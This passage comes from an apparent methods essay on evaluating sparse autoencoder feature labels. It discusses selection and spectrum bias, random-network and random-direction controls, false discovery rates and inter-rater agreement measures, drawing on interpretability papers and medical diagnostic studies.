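One known cause of such failures is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stops firing on algebra because a more specific feature fires there instead. Absorption may be linked to the study's finding that larger SAEs have less sensitive features. In SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend. The study excluded rare features and features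 that failed on shortened examples. This removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from the largest SAE, so the true size of the decline is uncertain.

Written passages are most useful for finding misses with little effort, which is valuable when a label such as "harmful requests" supports a safety claim. To estimate how often misses occur in practice, people still need to read a random sample of inputs on which the feature was silent. A language model asked for sentences about watermelon will tend to write typical ones, and a feature may do worse on the odd cases in real text. Passages that all contain the concept also can't reveal false alarms, so a feature that fired on every input would score 100%. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations built on generated inputs favour overly specific labels for the same reason.

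## Hand-picked demonstrations and control features

A study with well-chosen inputs and careful raters can measure how well one label fits one feature. But papers usually show only a few features, and most readers also want to know about the others. To judge the rest, they need to know how the researchers chose those few and how convincing a meaningless feature would have looked if presented the same way.

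### Three levels of selection

Researchers choose which features to show, and may present five after browsing several thousand. For each feature, they also choose which inputs to print, usually a handful on which it fires strongly. Some papers also demonstrate an intervention, in which researchers change a feature's activity and observe the effect on the model's output. They choose the prompt, the strength of the change and which outputs to print. Bricken and colleagues, for example, prompted their model with the numbers 1 to 10, set the Arabic-script feature to the highest value they had observed, and let the model continue. A different prompt or a lower value might have given a less clear result.

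Because these choices compound, a researcher who shows only the best tenth at each of three levels shows one in a thousand of the possible combinations, and may do so only because clear examples are easier to explain.

Medical researchers call a related problem spectrum bias. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. They thought a broader range, together with independent judgments of the test and the diagnosis, might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment over two tests, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a cancer marker. The problem is common in studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, which, according to the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, often include people whose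 condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice.

Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 40% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 89.5% in a study where 90% of the tumours are advanced, but 51% in a screening programme where 20% are advanced. Both figures are correct, and the difference would remain even if every patient had a biopsy. This distinguishes spectrum bias from verification bias, which arises when some patients are more likely than others to have their diagnosis checked.

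A feature's strong activations are the clear-cut cases. The Arabic feature, for instance, was far more precise at high activation than at very low activation. Inputs that don't activate a feature also range from easy to hard. Random English text is an easy comparison for the Hebrew feature that Bricken and colleagues describe, because that feature's weak false activations are mostly on text in other scripts.

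### What a picked example can support

A hand-picked feature can support the claim that at least one such feature exists, but not a claim about what most features are like. Bricken and colleagues made this distinction, calling their detailed study of a few features an "existence proof" and using a blinded annotator to assess typical features.

Even the claim that meaningful features exist needs more evidence than convincing examples if the researchers searched widely. If a dictionary has 30,000 meaningless features and the top-activating examples of 1% of them happen to look coherent, a search will find 300 convincing features, far more than the ten or so needed for a paper.

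Real dictionaries presumably contain some meaningful features too. Suppose these always look coherent, and compare two dictionaries of 30,000 features. In the first, half the features are meaningful, so 15,000 meaningful features look coherent, along with 150 meaningless ones that do so by chance. In the second, only 1% are meaningful, so 300 meaningful features and 297 meaningless ones look coherent. A researcher could pick ten coherent-looking examples from either dictionary. Ten features drawn at random would distinguish the two, since about five would look coherent in the first and most likely none in the second.

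This objection does not apply to the Arabic feature because its evidence goes far beyond a few examples. Arabic script was about 600 times as common among the tokens on which the feature fired as in the text overall, and a search through 4,096 features would not produce a gap that large by chance.

### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about coherent-looking examples. It examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. These came from a pool of 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

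The Quora questions that neuron 221 responded to most strongly asked what a song means. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a pilot rammed a German bomber. Its top sentences from the novels described characters taking something out of a briefcase or a pocket. Each set suggests an obvious label, but the three labels are unrelated.

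To see how general this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern that appeared in at least three sentences of a set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Some of the top-activating sets came from neurons and others from random directions in activation space.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
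|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

BERT's neurons look meaningful when compared with random sentences, but random directions do just as well. A study that included only the first comparison would have concluded that the neurons stand for concepts.

The bottom row also shows how readily people find patterns. In 14% of the random sets, both annotators saw a pattern, but on average each annotator saw one in about a third of the sets. A study with one rater and no random sets would not reveal this.

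Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to annotator error and partly to two properties of the data. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. On average, the team found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the collections.

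Some of the patterns were real, but the directions tracked a concept only within one collection of text. A label about songs might therefore predict neuron 221's activations quite well on new Quora questions but fail on novels. Testing the label on held-out inputs from the same collection would not reveal this failure, so Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing on several collections.

### Thirty features from the best sixty

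Feature selection still affects current work. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the numerical representations that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. The SAE they examined most closely has 3,072 features, of which 64 are active on any one text. A language model described each feature, and a scoring model used the description to estimate whether the feature would be active on other texts.

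Five medical experts did a similar task. The researchers drew 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores and chose 15 passages on which the feature fired and 15 on which it didn't. Each expert rated how likely the feature was to fire, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes"). The experts' average ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, with three misses and no false alarms. The AUROC (called AUC in the previous section) was 0.92.

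The result is good evidence that experts can use the best descriptions. It doesn't extend to the whole dictionary, because the researchers chose the 60 features for their high scores, and those 60 are only 2% of the total. The 30 features drawn at random from the 60 represent only those 60. The automated scores give a rough idea of the rest. Of the 3,072 features, 2,379 fired on enough texts to be scored, and their average AUROC was 0.74. Even if the top 60 all had perfect scores, the other 2,319 would average 0.73. On five collections of medical text that the SAE had not been trained on, the average fell to between 0.62 and 0.68.

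Selection may not explain the whole gap between 0.92 and 0.74, since five experts together may be better judges than a small language model. Separating the two explanations would require the experts to rate a random sample of the 2,379.

The automated ranking also depended partly on luck. Each feature's score was based on at most three activating and three silent texts. A model that learned nothing from a description would still rank all three activating texts above all three silent ones one time in 20. If all 2,379 descriptions were useless, about 119 would still get a perfect ranking, nearly twice the number in the top 60. The experts' high score suggests that most of the chosen descriptions were informative, not just lucky. This evidence is strong if the experts judged new passages, but weaker if they judged the passages used for the ranking.

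The inputs were also fairly easy. The automated test counted a text as activating a feature only if the feature was among the 20 strongest on that text, which excluded the 44 weaker features that were also active. The scoring model's average probability fell from 0.45 when a feature ranked in the top five on a text to 0.21 when it ranked between 16th and 20th.

With 30 passages, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 73% to 98% for the accuracy and 0.82 to 1 for the AUROC. Bouchacourt and Brison state their selection rule and describe the human study as small, but a reader who takes only the 0.92 from the paper will miss both points.

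### Features from untrained networks

Selection determines how far a result generalizes. Separately, some or all of a result might have appeared even if there had been nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

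*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Among neural networks, the natural candidate for such a system is one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran this control by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their model and training an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone provides. This conclusion was based on inspection, presumably by people who knew which model they were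 looking at.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea on larger models with automated scoring. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised the weights in several ways. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to predict whether the feature fired on those tokens.

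In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model, which is consistent with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automated scores did separate trained from random in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also ran a harsher control, in which each occurrence of a token, such as the word "file", got a new random representation. Scores for these features stayed near chance. The scoring method can therefore detect when features have no consistent relation to the text, but it can't show whether a consistent relation came from learning.

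A feature in a random network can have a correct label. If it fires only on the word "file", the label "the word *file*" is correct, even though the network has learned nothing about files. A random-network feature is therefore a good control for claims about learning, but a poor one for testing whether raters see patterns that aren't there.

Defenders of SAEs made a similar point when the study came out. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods and offered to "strongly bet" that SAE features from random networks are much worse in quality than those from real language models. Another noted that single-token features are the easiest to label, and that all three sample features from random networks in the study's appendix were single-token. This second commenter also described a feature that responds to a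 token's position in the text, which an SAE trained on a random network would not contain, but still called the study a valid contribution.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and did not increase in this way. Both sides therefore agree that trained networks yield richer features and that the usual score does not capture this difference. They disagree about how much this should worry people who have relied on the score. Blinded raters could easily settle the bet about quality by describing features from trained and random networks, shown in mixed order. Single-token features would need separate treatment, because their number alone would reveal the source.

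### Random parts in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. On automated label scores, where guessing gives 0.5, ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90 and one of the partly randomised versions averaged 0.87. In the abstract, they present this as evidence that random baselines match trained SAEs.

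That version is not very random. Each feature's direction in the decoder had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Two random directions in a space with over 2,000 dimensions have a similarity of about 0.02, but a feature under this rule can reach 0.6 with almost any direction. The encoder, which determines when the feature fires, was trained without restriction. A label describes when a feature fires, so the relevant control is the version in which the encoder's directions were frozen at random values. In that version, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

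This figure is lower than 0.87 suggests, but it's still troubling. Nearly a third of those features got respectable scores, even though they are random directions with a learned threshold, similar to the random directions in BERT. Korznikov and colleagues stress that they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves.

Researchers can also check whether a feature returns when they retrain the SAE from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a randomised GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could get high label scores but did not recur across such runs. Recurrence is therefore useful evidence that a feature reflects something in the trained network. However, many features from trained networks also fail to recur. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026)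 found that only 30% of features were shared across runs in an SAE with 131,000 features. Hand-picked examples can make recurrence seem more common. Bricken and colleagues found a counterpart of their Arabic feature in a second model, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two, and similar counterparts for other features they had selected. A feature that fails to recur may still have an accurate label, but researchers who rely on it should know that retraining could remove it.

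### Matching the control to the claim

The controls described so far remove different things, and a study should pick the ones that correspond to its claim.

| Control | What it takes away | What raters' answers reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of inputs | Any link between the feature and the inputs | How often raters see patterns in anything |
| A random direction in the same network | The method's choice of direction | Whether the feature is clearer than an arbitrary direction |
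| A feature from an untrained network | Everything the network learned | Whether the pattern depends on training |
| A label from another feature | The match between label and feature | Whether raters reject labels that don't fit |
| A catch trial with an obvious answer | The difficulty | Whether the rater is paying attention |

Mismatched labels are easy to make, because researchers only have to swap labels they already have. They are also the most direct test of whether a rater is inclined to approve. If raters accept 85% of the true labels and 60% of the swapped ones, most of their approval has little to do with whether the label fits the feature. Swaps can also expose labels that are too vague. A label such as "text about people" will seem to fit many features, so raters will accept it even when it is assigned to the wrong one.

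Spectrum bias also applies to the controls. A random swap might label a watermelon feature "Hebrew text", which any rater would reject. Raters who catch every such swap may still accept "citrus fruit" for a feature that fires only on lemons. A study therefore needs some swaps between features with similar activity, and should report their acceptance rate separately.

Catch trials, like those Zimmermann and colleagues used to screen online participants, can't replace the other controls. An attentive person may answer every obvious question correctly and still find patterns in random sentences, as the BERT annotators did.

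Some features that should pass are also worth including. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this for automated tests, using artificial data whose true features are known. It includes a perfect SAE, built from those true features, alongside three deliberately damaged ones. If raters reject a feature whose meaning is certain, the task or the display is at fault, and low scores for other features are weak evidence against them.

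Controls take computing time, but a basic significance test needs few of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if a trained network beats all of *B* randomised versions, the p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is below 0.05 when *B* is 20. Some versions, such as those made by rotating the activations at random, take almost no computing, but retraining takes more. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours to train on one processor, so training one for each of 20 random networks would take about ten days.

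### False discovery rates

When researchers search a whole dictionary, some meaningless features will pass any test. The false discovery rate is the expected share of meaningless features among those that pass. Control features allow a simple estimate:

false share ≤ (share of controls that pass × number of features searched) / number of features that pass

In the dictionary of 30,000 features, a 1% pass rate among controls implies at most 300 false passes. These are likely to be no more than about 10% of all passes if 3,000 features pass, but could be up to 75% if only 400 do. The formula gives an upper limit because it treats every feature searched as meaningless. It also depends on an accurate pass rate for the controls, and small rates are hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 controls and have none pass.

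Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a more elaborate version of this idea to find features connected with sentiment in film reviews. The method builds an artificial partner, called a knockoff, for each feature. The knockoff has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with sentiment. A classifier then receives all the features and all the knockoffs and learns to predict whether a review is positive. Each feature *j* gets the score

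*W*ⱼ = |weight of feature *j*| − |weight of its knockoff|

A feature that is irrelevant to sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of clear losses therefore estimates how many of the clear wins are due to chance. The method looks for the lowest threshold *t* at which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar started with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features from the smallest Pythia model, kept the 512 features with the highest average activity, and selected 129 of these. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below their knockoffs by at least the threshold.

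The paper says that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions, and the share in any one study can be higher. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features well. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a doubtful match for SAE features that are often exactly zero. The paper describes the other 75% of the 512 as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature that misses the threshold may still be weakly related to sentiment.

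The method's main limitation for evaluating labels is that it tests features for a connection with sentiment and doesn't use their labels. A feature that fires on Hebrew text would fail this test even if its label were accurate, and a feature that passes could still be mislabeled. To control the rate of false labels, researchers need to apply the same reasoning to raters' judgments, using mismatched labels as the knockoffs.

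### Turning a demonstration into evidence

Demonstrations benefit most when researchers write down a rule for selecting features before looking at them. A rule such as "the ten features most active on these 500 harmful requests" would lead anyone with the same data to the same ten features, whereas "features that illustrate the range of concepts" leaves the choice to the researcher's judgment.

Researchers should also report how many features they searched, counting every layer, SAE and retrained version. Finding one impressive feature among 50 is very different from finding one among 30,000, but readers can't tell which happened from the example alone. If the search was informal, even a rough number helps.

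A paper can give readers a sense of the dictionary by printing ten randomly drawn features from the same SAE next to the chosen one, in the same format, with their labels and the same number of examples. If blinded raters judge the chosen feature among these ten and some controls, their ratings can also show whether it is exceptional or typical.

Testing the label on new inputs then helps show whether the feature was a lucky find. Suppose raters use the label to predict whether the feature fires on ten inputs, each equally likely to be active or silent. If the label is unrelated to the feature, they will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. Of the 300 meaningless features that looked convincing in the earlier example, fewer than one would pass on average. This works only if the coincidence doesn't carry over to the new inputs. In BERT it could carry over within a collection, so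 some of the inputs should come from a different kind of text, and some should activate the feature only weakly.

The same precautions apply to interventions. Researchers can fix the prompts and intervention strengths in advance, publish every output or a random sample, and make the same changes to a few random features. These comparisons are needed even when the effect is strong. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether changing an SAE's features could alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72, and SAEs with a frozen random encoder still scored 0.63.

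These requirements apply when someone cites an example to support a claim, but not when a researcher is only looking for ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, and a striking example found by browsing is a good reason to start a study.

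## Agreement between raters

When several people judge the same features, researchers usually report how often they agreed, but high agreement doesn't prove accuracy because raters can make the same mistake. The two annotators in the BERT study, for example, mostly agreed that they saw patterns even for random directions. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is right and the other is wrong, so low agreement proves that somebody is often wrong. If they agree on 80% of features, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 90%, if they are right every time they agree.

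### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same answer. Some of it is luck. If two raters each call 60 of 100 features interpretable, they would agree on about 52 even if they chose at random (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these raters agree on 80 features, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.58. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

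Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, most often in proportion to the square of the distance between the two ratings. On the "No", "Maybe", "Yes" scale of the Gated SAE study, a disagreement between "No" and "Yes" would count four times as much as one between "Maybe" and "Yes".

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings from several people. It splits the variance of the ratings into three parts: real differences between items (σ²ᵢ), differences in how harsh the raters are (σ²ᵣ), and everything else (σ²ₑ). The version for a single rater's score is

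ICC = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

For two raters, weighted kappa with squared distances comes out close to this ICC, so the two can be compared.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of raters and with missing answers. The answers can be categories, grades or numbers, as long as the researcher defines the distance between two answers.

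| Kind of answer | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa (an extension) for more |
| Ordered grades | Weighted kappa for two raters, the ICC or alpha for more |
| Numbers, such as an estimated activation | ICC |
| Any of these, with different raters for different features | Krippendorff's alpha |

### The kappa paradox

Kappa can look terrible when raters agree almost all the time. Suppose two raters judge 100 features like this:

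| | Rater 2: interpretable | Rater 2: not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: interpretable** | 90 | 5 |
| **Rater 1: not interpretable** | 5 | 0 |

Raw agreement is 90%. Each rater said "interpretable" 95 times out of 100, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

The kappa of −0.05 points to a real gap in the evidence, because the raters never agreed that any particular feature was uninterpretable. They may be good judges who saw mostly good features, or they may approve of nearly everything and object at random. We can't tell which from these data. A common substitute for kappa fixes chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.80 here, but that only restates the 90% agreement on a different scale.

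It is better to publish the four counts and report agreement separately for each answer, which shows where the raters agree and where they don't. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared "yes" answers divided by all "yes" answers from both raters, here 180 / 190, or 95%. Negative agreement, calculated the same way for "no", is 0 / 10, or 0%.

Changing the sample helps more than changing the statistic. Suppose the researchers add 100 control features, and both raters reject 90 of them and disagree on the other 10, each accepting five. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. Easy controls would also raise kappa, so some controls should be hard to reject.

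### How far doctors agree

Medical studies give a sense of how closely trained raters agree. Elmore, Wells and colleagues (1994), in *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms*, had ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms, 27 of them from women with confirmed breast cancer. The radiologists did not know the diagnoses or the hypothesis. The median weighted agreement between pairs was 78%, and the weighted kappa was 0.47. Howard (1994), in *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, analysed the same readings and found that all ten radiologists chose the same diagnostic category for only nine of the 150 women.

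The radiologists disagreed partly because they used different thresholds. Sensitivity ranged from 37% to 85%, and the radiologists who caught more cancers often recommended further tests for more healthy women too. When the radiologists read the films again five months later, they agreed with their own earlier readings more than they had agreed with one another's, although seven of the ten didn't realise they had seen the films before. Their differences were therefore partly due to settled habits rather than lapses of attention.

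The rate of disagreement also depends on how researchers count it. When ten radiologists read the same mammograms, one recommended routine follow-up and another a biopsy in 3% of pairwise comparisons, but this happened for 25% of the women. The second figure is higher because ten radiologists form 45 pairs, and a woman counted if any one pair disagreed this way. Kopans (1994) argued in an accompanying editorial, *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, that the study's design had amplified the disagreement. Researchers who report "disagreement on 25% of features" should state how many raters judged each feature.

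Pathologists also vary in how they judge tissue under a microscope. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 pathologists, who each judged 60 slides, with those of three experts. The diagnoses matched in 5,194 of 6,900 interpretations (75.3%). According to EBSCO's *Atypical Hyperplasia on Breast Biopsy may be Misinterpreted by Experienced Pathologists*, 30% of the cases were atypia, abnormal growth that falls short of cancer. Pathologists gave these a milder diagnosis 35% of the time (Jensen, 2015, *Diagnostic concordance in breast biopsies*). They called another 17% ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, according to the evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* That leaves about 48% in agreement with the experts, compared with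 an average of about 87% for the other diagnoses.

The overall 75.3% therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases the researchers included, and Elmore and colleagues caution that they deliberately chose difficult specimens. The figure also measures agreement with the opinion of an expert panel. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes how the experts first judged the slides independently and then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. For most feature labels, agreement on atypia is a better benchmark than the overall figure, because atypia lies between two clearer categories and people have to decide where its edges are.

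### Two interpretability studies from 2026

Of two recent interpretability papers, one reports very high agreement between raters and the other very low. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents an AI agent that describes what activates an SAE feature, which words the feature promotes in the model's output, and how the two are connected. For instance, a feature might fire on words about cats and promote "cute" and "lovely". Two researchers with experience of SAEs judged 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. They rated the plausibility of each connection from 1 to 5 and classified it as "Equivalent" (the same concept at both ends), "Shift" (different concepts with an identifiable link) or "Break" (no coherent link).

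On plausibility, the two annotators' weighted kappa was 0.841, and 92.5% of their ratings were within one point of each other. This agreement is high, but it was easier to reach because Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores. When they treated a rating of 4 or more as a pass, the annotators agreed on 37 of 40 features, with a kappa of 0.826. If both annotators had passed 90% of the features, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.58. With only 40 features, the 95% confidence interval for the raw agreement runs from about 80% to 97%. The results show that the annotators tell good connections from bad ones in much the same way, but not that the connections they both found plausible are correct.

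The two annotators agreed less on the type of connection, giving the same label in 28 of 40 cases, with a kappa of 0.576. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 29%. If the annotators had used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least 33%, so their proportions must have differed. The possible counts show that in at least 11 of the 12 disagreements, one annotator chose a particular label where the other chose a particular alternative. The annotators seem to have differed over where to draw the line between those two labels, and a written rule with a few borderline examples might remove most of these disagreements.

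The published figures don't show which category boundary the raters drew differently. If it was the one between "Equivalent" and "Shift", the disagreement affects one of the paper's main findings, that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions at both ends are not "Equivalent". A language model sorted the features, so that share would depend on which rater's boundary it followed.

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, July 2026), nine evaluators per model rated a chatbot's answers to questions about the components of two image models. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness. Rating these explanations on a scale is similar to rating feature labels.

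| | First model (generates faces) | Second model (classifies images) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| ICC, single rater | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| ICC, average of nine raters | 0.377 | 0.353 |
| Same rating | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |

Chouman and colleagues describe the last row as strong practical agreement, but these rates are not evidence that the evaluators thought hard about every answer, though they may have. The averages are near 4, so most ratings were probably 3, 4 or 5. People choosing at random among those three grades would average 4, match exactly 33% of the time and come within one point 78% of the time. The evaluators seem to do much better than chance when compared with people choosing at random among all five grades, who would match exactly only 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time.

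The paper attributes the low ICC to calibration. Experts gave lower ratings than beginners, by 0.41 points for the first model and 0.65 for the second. A difference in harshness does lower the ICC, even if everyone ranks the answers in the same order, but this one is too small to explain the result. The agreement rates imply that ratings of the same answer had a variance of at least 0.66 for the first model and 0.70 for the second. Differences between beginners, intermediates and experts account for only about 0.05 and 0.11 of this, and removing them would raise both ICCs to about 0.07. Individual evaluators may also have been harsh or lenient in ways unrelated to expertise. But for the first model, differences in harshness would have to explain about 90% of the variance to raise the ICC to 0.40, and reliability below that is poor by the paper's own benchmark.

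Chouman and colleagues also say that evaluators agreed on relative quality, citing Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings. Here it compares how evaluators ranked the seven qualities, not the answers. Its values were 0.26 and 0.083, and nine people ranking at random would average 0.11.

A more charitable explanation is that the answers were all about equally good. If the items differ little, the variance between them, σ²ᵢ, is close to zero and even excellent raters will have a low ICC, just as raters who see only good features can have a kappa near zero. Mixing in deliberately wrong answers would have tested this. Without them, the ratings show that people generally liked the chatbot's answers, but not which answers were better.

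### Resolving a split

When raters disagree, researchers must decide what to record. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared the main options on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists judged every image. The researchers combined each panel's answers by majority vote, by discussion, or by counting a finding as present if any reader saw it. They then measured how well the two panels' verdicts matched. Agreement within a panel would have been a poor measure because discussion is bound to raise it.

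The table gives Krippendorff's alpha:

| Finding | Two individuals | Majority vote | Any reader | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

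Majority voting beat individual readers for every finding, but no method was best throughout. Duggan and colleagues explain the differences by sorting disagreements into three kinds. In a detection disagreement, some readers have overlooked something, such as a subtle fracture, and usually accept it once a colleague points it out. In a thresholding disagreement, readers see the same thing but differ on whether it counts. In a classification disagreement, they differ on what it is.

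A single mammogram can produce all three. After the second reading, Howard's team brought eight of the ten radiologists together to discuss the films they had disagreed on. On one film, from a woman who did not have cancer, a radiologist was shocked to have missed an asymmetry between the breasts, while another considered it within the normal range. Some specks of calcium on the same film looked harmless to one radiologist and worrying to another.

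The same distinctions apply when raters mark where a concept occurs in text. If one rater spots a Hebrew word in a long English passage and the others miss it, a majority vote would wrongly discard the find. It makes more sense to show the others the word and ask again. If raters differ over whether a comma between Hebrew words counts as Hebrew, they need a rule. If they can't tell whether a passage is legal advice or fiction about lawyers, they probably need to see more of the surrounding text.

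The main risk of discussion is that a confident or senior person sways the others. In the X-ray study, readers discussed cases through anonymous written comments and settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds. The two panels still differed in places. After discussion, one panel called more images positive for five of the six findings, and the panels reached opposite conclusions on one image of a possible collapsed lung. Researchers who use discussion should therefore save the independent answers first and calculate agreement from those. Like Duggan and colleagues, they have no later diagnosis to check the result against, so a method that makes panels more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

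### Keeping the split as data

Majority voting treats a two-to-one verdict like a unanimous one. The Bayesian method described earlier partly distinguishes them, but it still assumes that there is a single right answer and that the minority was wrong. When the boundary between categories is a matter of convention, the split in votes may be the best description of the case.

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, took this approach with prostate cancer. Pathologists grade the disease by the shapes that glands form in the tissue, and they often disagree about neighbouring grades. Even on overall grades for whole biopsies, three pathologists in one of the study's datasets had weighted kappas of 0.751 to 0.836 with one another. The researchers took an SAE with 2,048 features and trained it further to predict,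 for each small patch of tissue, the fraction *v* of three readers who had marked a given shape there. The loss for a prediction *p* was

−[*v* log *p* + (1 − *v*) log(1 − *p*)]

which is lowest when *p* equals *v*. A patch that one reader in three marked therefore pulls the prediction towards 0.33, whereas a majority vote would have set the target to 0.

The training linked 69 features to six shapes, so their names came from the readers' marks instead of from someone looking at top-activating examples. The researchers tested each group of features on tissue marked by readers whose marks were not used in training. The groups for cords of cells, solid groups, well-formed glands and cribriform (sieve-like) glands had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95. The group for poorly formed and fused glands reached only 0.76. The group for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour) reached 0.72, ranging from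 0.72 to 0.86 over seven training runs. Only one of the five features named after comedonecrosis was more strongly associated with it than with any other shape.

The approach is promising, but the results don't show that keeping the readers' split votes improved the features, because they include no comparison with a version trained on majority votes. The test also used a majority vote, counting a shape as present where at least two of the three readers had marked it.

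A simple way to preserve disagreement between raters is to report precision under several rules for counting votes. For example, if a feature fires on ten inputs, all three raters might find the concept in five of them, two raters in another four, and nobody in the last. Precision is then 90% by majority vote, 77% if each input counts by its share of votes, and 50% if all three raters must find the concept. Reporting all three figures shows how much the result depends on borderline cases. With only three raters, however, a two-to-one split can also mean that one of them was careless. Having raters judge some inputs twice, weeks apart, helps distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. A rater who repeats a minority answer probably understands the concept differently, while one whose answers change at random is adding noise.

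### A bad label or a vague concept

Disagreement between raters doesn't by itself show that a label is wrong. Raters may agree perfectly about where Hebrew text occurs while the feature labelled "Hebrew text" fires on something else. They may also argue endlessly about "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" when the neuron does respond to foliage. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare the raters' marks, made without seeing the activations, both with each other and with the feature's activity:

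| Raters agree on where the concept occurs | Their marks match the feature's activity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
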